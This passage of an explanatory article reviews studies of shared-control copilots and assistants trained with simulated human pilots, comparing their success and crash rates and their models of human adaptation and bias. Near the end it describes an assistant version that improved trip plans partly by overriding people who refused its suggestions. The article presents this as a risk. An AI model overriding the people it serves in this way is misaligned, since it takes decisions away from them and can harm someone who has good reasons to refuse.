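The copilot trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as well as the copilot trained with that pilot (29% against 31%). With 100 episodes, each rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. This result is the main evidence for pretraining a copilot without a pilot.

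The noisy pilot's results are a reason not to rely on this. In the table above, the noisy pilot succeeded in only 4% of episodes with the same copilot, and at least five times as often with any copilot that had practised with an active pilot. The same copilot may have done harm, since elsewhere in the paper the noisy pilot succeeds in 15% of episodes by itself. That comparison is less safe because the 15% comes from a different table, and the settings may differ. Only one of the two tables gives a tolerance for each pilot, and the steering-only sensor pilot's rates also differ between them (6% and 46%).

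One possible reason is that a copilot practising alone never learns what key presses mean, so the pilot's goal affects the flight only through the presses that the tolerance rule allows. That may be enough for the laggy pilot, whose presses are late but well chosen, but not for a pilot whose random presses are also allowed.

Reddy and colleagues expected each copilot to work best with the pilot it had trained with. Only the sensor pilot's results clearly fit that prediction. The laggy pilot did best with the noisy pilot's copilot, though the difference could be chance.

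### Cloned novices and real ones

The 2020 study repeated the exercise with 1,000 episodes per pair, so chance matters much less. These are the results for Lunar Lander:

| Copilot's practice pilot | Laggy: success | Laggy: crashes | Noisy: success | Noisy: crashes | Imitation: success | Imitation: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.389 | 0.567 | 0.199 | 0.794 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
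| Laggy | 0.552 | 0.397 | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.988 |
| Noisy | 0.828 | 0.073 | 0.866 | 0.036 | 0.147 | 0.481 |
| Imitation | 0.624 | 0.293 | 0.602 | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The noisy pilot's copilot helped the laggy pilot far more than the laggy pilot's own copilot did. One sentence in the paper says the laggy pilot does best with its own copilot, but the table and the next sentence contradict it. Training and testing a copilot with the same pilot made the most difference to the clones' crash rate. Only the copilot trained with clones kept them in the air, cutting crashes from 99.6% to 1.5%. Their success rate stayed at 0.3%, so nearly all the flights ended in neither a crash nor a success, as also happened on the simulated drone.

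People succeeded 90% of the time with the copilot that Schaff and Walter had trained with clones, although the clones themselves had succeeded only 0.3% of the time with it. The clones' results were a very poor guide to how the copilot would work for people, who can change tactics once it keeps the lander in the air. From this table alone, anyone would have chosen the copilot trained with the noisy pilot.

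A simulated pilot that is poor for testing a copilot can evidently still be useful for training one. But no people flew with the copilot trained with the noisy pilot, so we can't tell whether training with clones made the copilot better for people than training with random noise would have.

Sha and colleagues found cloning much less useful for their robot arm, for which they had only a few minutes of recordings. Their preferred surrogate looks up the recorded commands closest to the current one, picks one of them, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that recording, without using a network. They added bursts of smooth random movement so that the copilot would also practise with movements slightly different from the recorded ones.

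They compared this replay pilot with a clone trained on a similar amount of data. The numbers show how much of the final turn of the nut each pilot completed on average in simulation, where 1 means all of it:

| Copilot's practice pilot | Laggy | Noisy | Expert | Clone | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Clone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
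| Replay | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The copilot trained with the clone ruined even the expert's attempts. Sha and colleagues think that the copilot rarely earned the success bonus when training with such a weak pilot, so it learned to pursue the general reward instead. That would also explain why clones worked in Lunar Lander, where the copilot only had to learn to prevent crashes and pilots that crash constantly provide plenty of practice.

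The table's comparison is biased toward the replay pilot's copilot, though, because the expert learned from 2,000 successful runs made with that copilot, and the laggy and noisy pilots are handicapped versions of the expert. Even so, the copilot slightly reduced the expert's progress with the peg, from 0.99 to 0.93. The test with real novices on the gear task is better evidence. They did better with the replay pilot's copilot than with the clone's, and were more inclined to say it followed their intent.

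### More variety in practice

Schaff and Walter suggest that the noisy pilot trained a better copilot because it provided more variety. Random actions tip the lander into positions that a competent pilot would avoid, and the copilot learns to recover from them. But in early experiments, a copilot trained with a mixture of all three pilots produced only slight gains for the laggy and noisy pilots, and the clones crashed significantly more often.

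Training with a mixture of pilots gives the copilot more situations to learn from, but it can make the pilot's inputs harder to interpret. In the earlier example with two landing sites, one left press should raise the belief in the left site to 0.73 for an ordinary pilot, but only to 0.57 for a pilot with a habit of steering left. A copilot that practised equally with both would settle on 0.64, which is wrong for either. With memory, it could learn to recognise which pilot it has and adjust, but only if someone like that pilot took part in training. Adding random slips to training can't replace including a pilot with a habit, because random slips don't favour one direction as a habit does.

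### People who get used to the copilot

Even a perfect model of a person becomes inaccurate if the person's behavior changes. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, quadrotor pilots gave commands at a steady rate when flying alone, but with the copilot they learned to aim the camera and then let go of the keys. A surrogate built from the unaided flights would keep giving commands to the end.

Suppose that in unaided recordings, pilots who are happy with the drone's direction let go of the keys 20% of the time, and pilots who have lost track of the target do so 40% of the time. The copilot learns that letting go is 2-to-1 evidence of a lost pilot. Once pilots discover that letting go lets the copilot fly, the happy ones do it 80% of the time, while the lost ones still do it 40% of the time. Letting go is now 2-to-1 evidence of a happy pilot, but the copilot still treats it as evidence of a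 lost one.

Sha and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: their replay pilot assumes that people move the same way with and without help. They suggest updating the surrogate during use.

Another approach is to model how people adapt. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the simulated person considers only the last few exchanges with the robot. The person's inclination to follow the robot's lead is represented by a number called *adaptability*, which the robot estimates as they work together. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), many people adapted in experiments, and the teams performed better than when only the robot adapted, while people trusted the robot about as much. Adaptation helps if the robot's plan is better. A copilot that can't observe the goal has less reason to assume its plan is better, and a very adaptable person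 may give up a good plan for a worse one.

Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, keep revising the model of the person during use. They first calculate a set of possible human policies, starting with the simplest human, who ignores the robot. They then calculate the robot's best response to that human, the next human's response to that robot, and so on. During control, the robot compares the system's actual movement with what each policy predicts and gives more weight to policies that predict well.

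A *forgetting factor* gives older evidence less weight, so the estimate can adapt when a person's behavior changes. With a factor of 0.9, for instance, an error from 20 steps ago has only 12% of its original weight. The robot then chooses its next action using the probabilities of all the candidate policies. In simulation, this performed better than assuming the most likely policy or averaging the robot's stored responses.

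But no real people took part, and the method can't identify behaviour outside its set of policies. It also uses the system's equations of motion and an objective the robot already has, so it addresses uncertainty about how a person acts but not about what the person wants.

Adaptation affects user studies too. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people controlled two robot arms, and those without assistance reported lower average workload on the first task than either assisted group. The paper suggests that sharing control with an active assistant causes friction until people get used to it. A short trial may therefore underrate a copilot, and a new copilot trained on recordings from that trial would be fitted to people who were still adjusting to assistance.

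### Advice that people turn down

People may also respond to help in a biased way. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an assistant that only gives advice, so the person makes every decision. In their model, the person first picks an action $a$, then considers the recommended action $a'$ and switches with probability

$$p(a\to a')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big[-\beta_2\big(\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a)\big)\big]}$$

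$\hat Q$ is what the person believes each action is worth, and $\beta_2$ sets how reliably they pick the action they believe is better. With $\beta_2=2$, they accept advice 88% of the time when it seems one point better, and 12% of the time when it seems one point worse. If they misjudge the advice, they can reject it even when it would have helped them.

One of the tasks is to plan a day trip from 100 sights. About half the simulated people have an *anchoring bias* and refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant suggests a museum 800 metres away, the person says no, and the assistant started with even odds that they like museums. Without the bias, people who like museums would reject the suggestion 10% of the time and people who don't would reject it 90% of the time. An assistant that ignores the bias now gives only a 10% chance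 that the person likes museums. If it allows for a 50% chance of the bias, its estimate is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}{(0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1)+(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times1)}\approx0.37$$

The assistant could then suggest a nearby museum to find out more. Over 75 simulated runs, the assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had it.

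In the other task, simulated people run a shop's inventory and are either optimistic or pessimistic about demand. If average demand is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an optimist might plan for 12 and a pessimist for 8. They averaged 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice, which is close to the 187.6 scored by a program that had the true reward and made all the decisions.

These conditions are favourable because the simulated people follow the same model that the assistant uses to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that model is wrong. For example, a person with a bad knee would also refuse a distant museum, but for a good reason. If the assistant mistakes that refusal for a bias and only gives advice, it does little harm, since the person can refuse again. One version of their assistant could also change the trip directly. This version produced better trips early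 on, partly by bypassing people who refused good suggestions. But it could also make the person with the bad knee walk to the museum, and a copilot that overrides its pilot carries the same risk.

### Operators with different amounts of practice

*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) deals with differences between operators by adding artificial variation to recordings. A person wearing a headset uses two handheld controllers to demonstrate all or part of a task, and the robot then does the task alone, so the two don't share control in real time.

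The researchers add random noise to an expert's recorded movements and train a network to recover the expert's actions. They also keep only the points in each recording where the path changes shape, such as the moment of grasping, and cut off the ends of some recordings so the network learns to work from incomplete demonstrations.

Eleven people were randomly assigned to practise for 30, 60 or 120 minutes, then tried direct control, Adaptor, and an earlier assistance method called HAJL. The study included six tasks, such as folding a shirt and putting pens in a holder.

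| Method | Success after 30 minutes' practice | After 60 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 38.4% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| HAJL | 48.8% | 71.3% | 87.0% |
| Adaptor | 83.2% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

People with the least practice did about as well with Adaptor as people with the most practice did with direct control. The gap between people with 30 and 120 minutes of practice shrank from 44 percentage points with direct control to 11 with Adaptor, partly because rates above 90% can't rise much further.

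Liu and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 5.7 for Adaptor and 22.1 for direct control as evidence that Adaptor works consistently for different people. But these figures are the spread of the three averages in each row, so they measure the effect of practice. Two people with equal practice but very different habits could still get very different results, and groups of about four people are too small to show much about that.

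In two simulated tasks, success was lowest with almost no noise, because the network had learned one demonstrator's style. Success rose with moderate noise and fell again when there was enough noise to hide what the person was trying to do. Because the noise at each step is independent, it resembles an unsteady hand more than a consistent habit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still misreads people whose movements are very different from the demonstrator's, such as untrained novices. Participants rated Adaptor highest on nine of ten measures. The exception was perceived safety, which the paper attributes to participants being unable to intervene once the robot had started.
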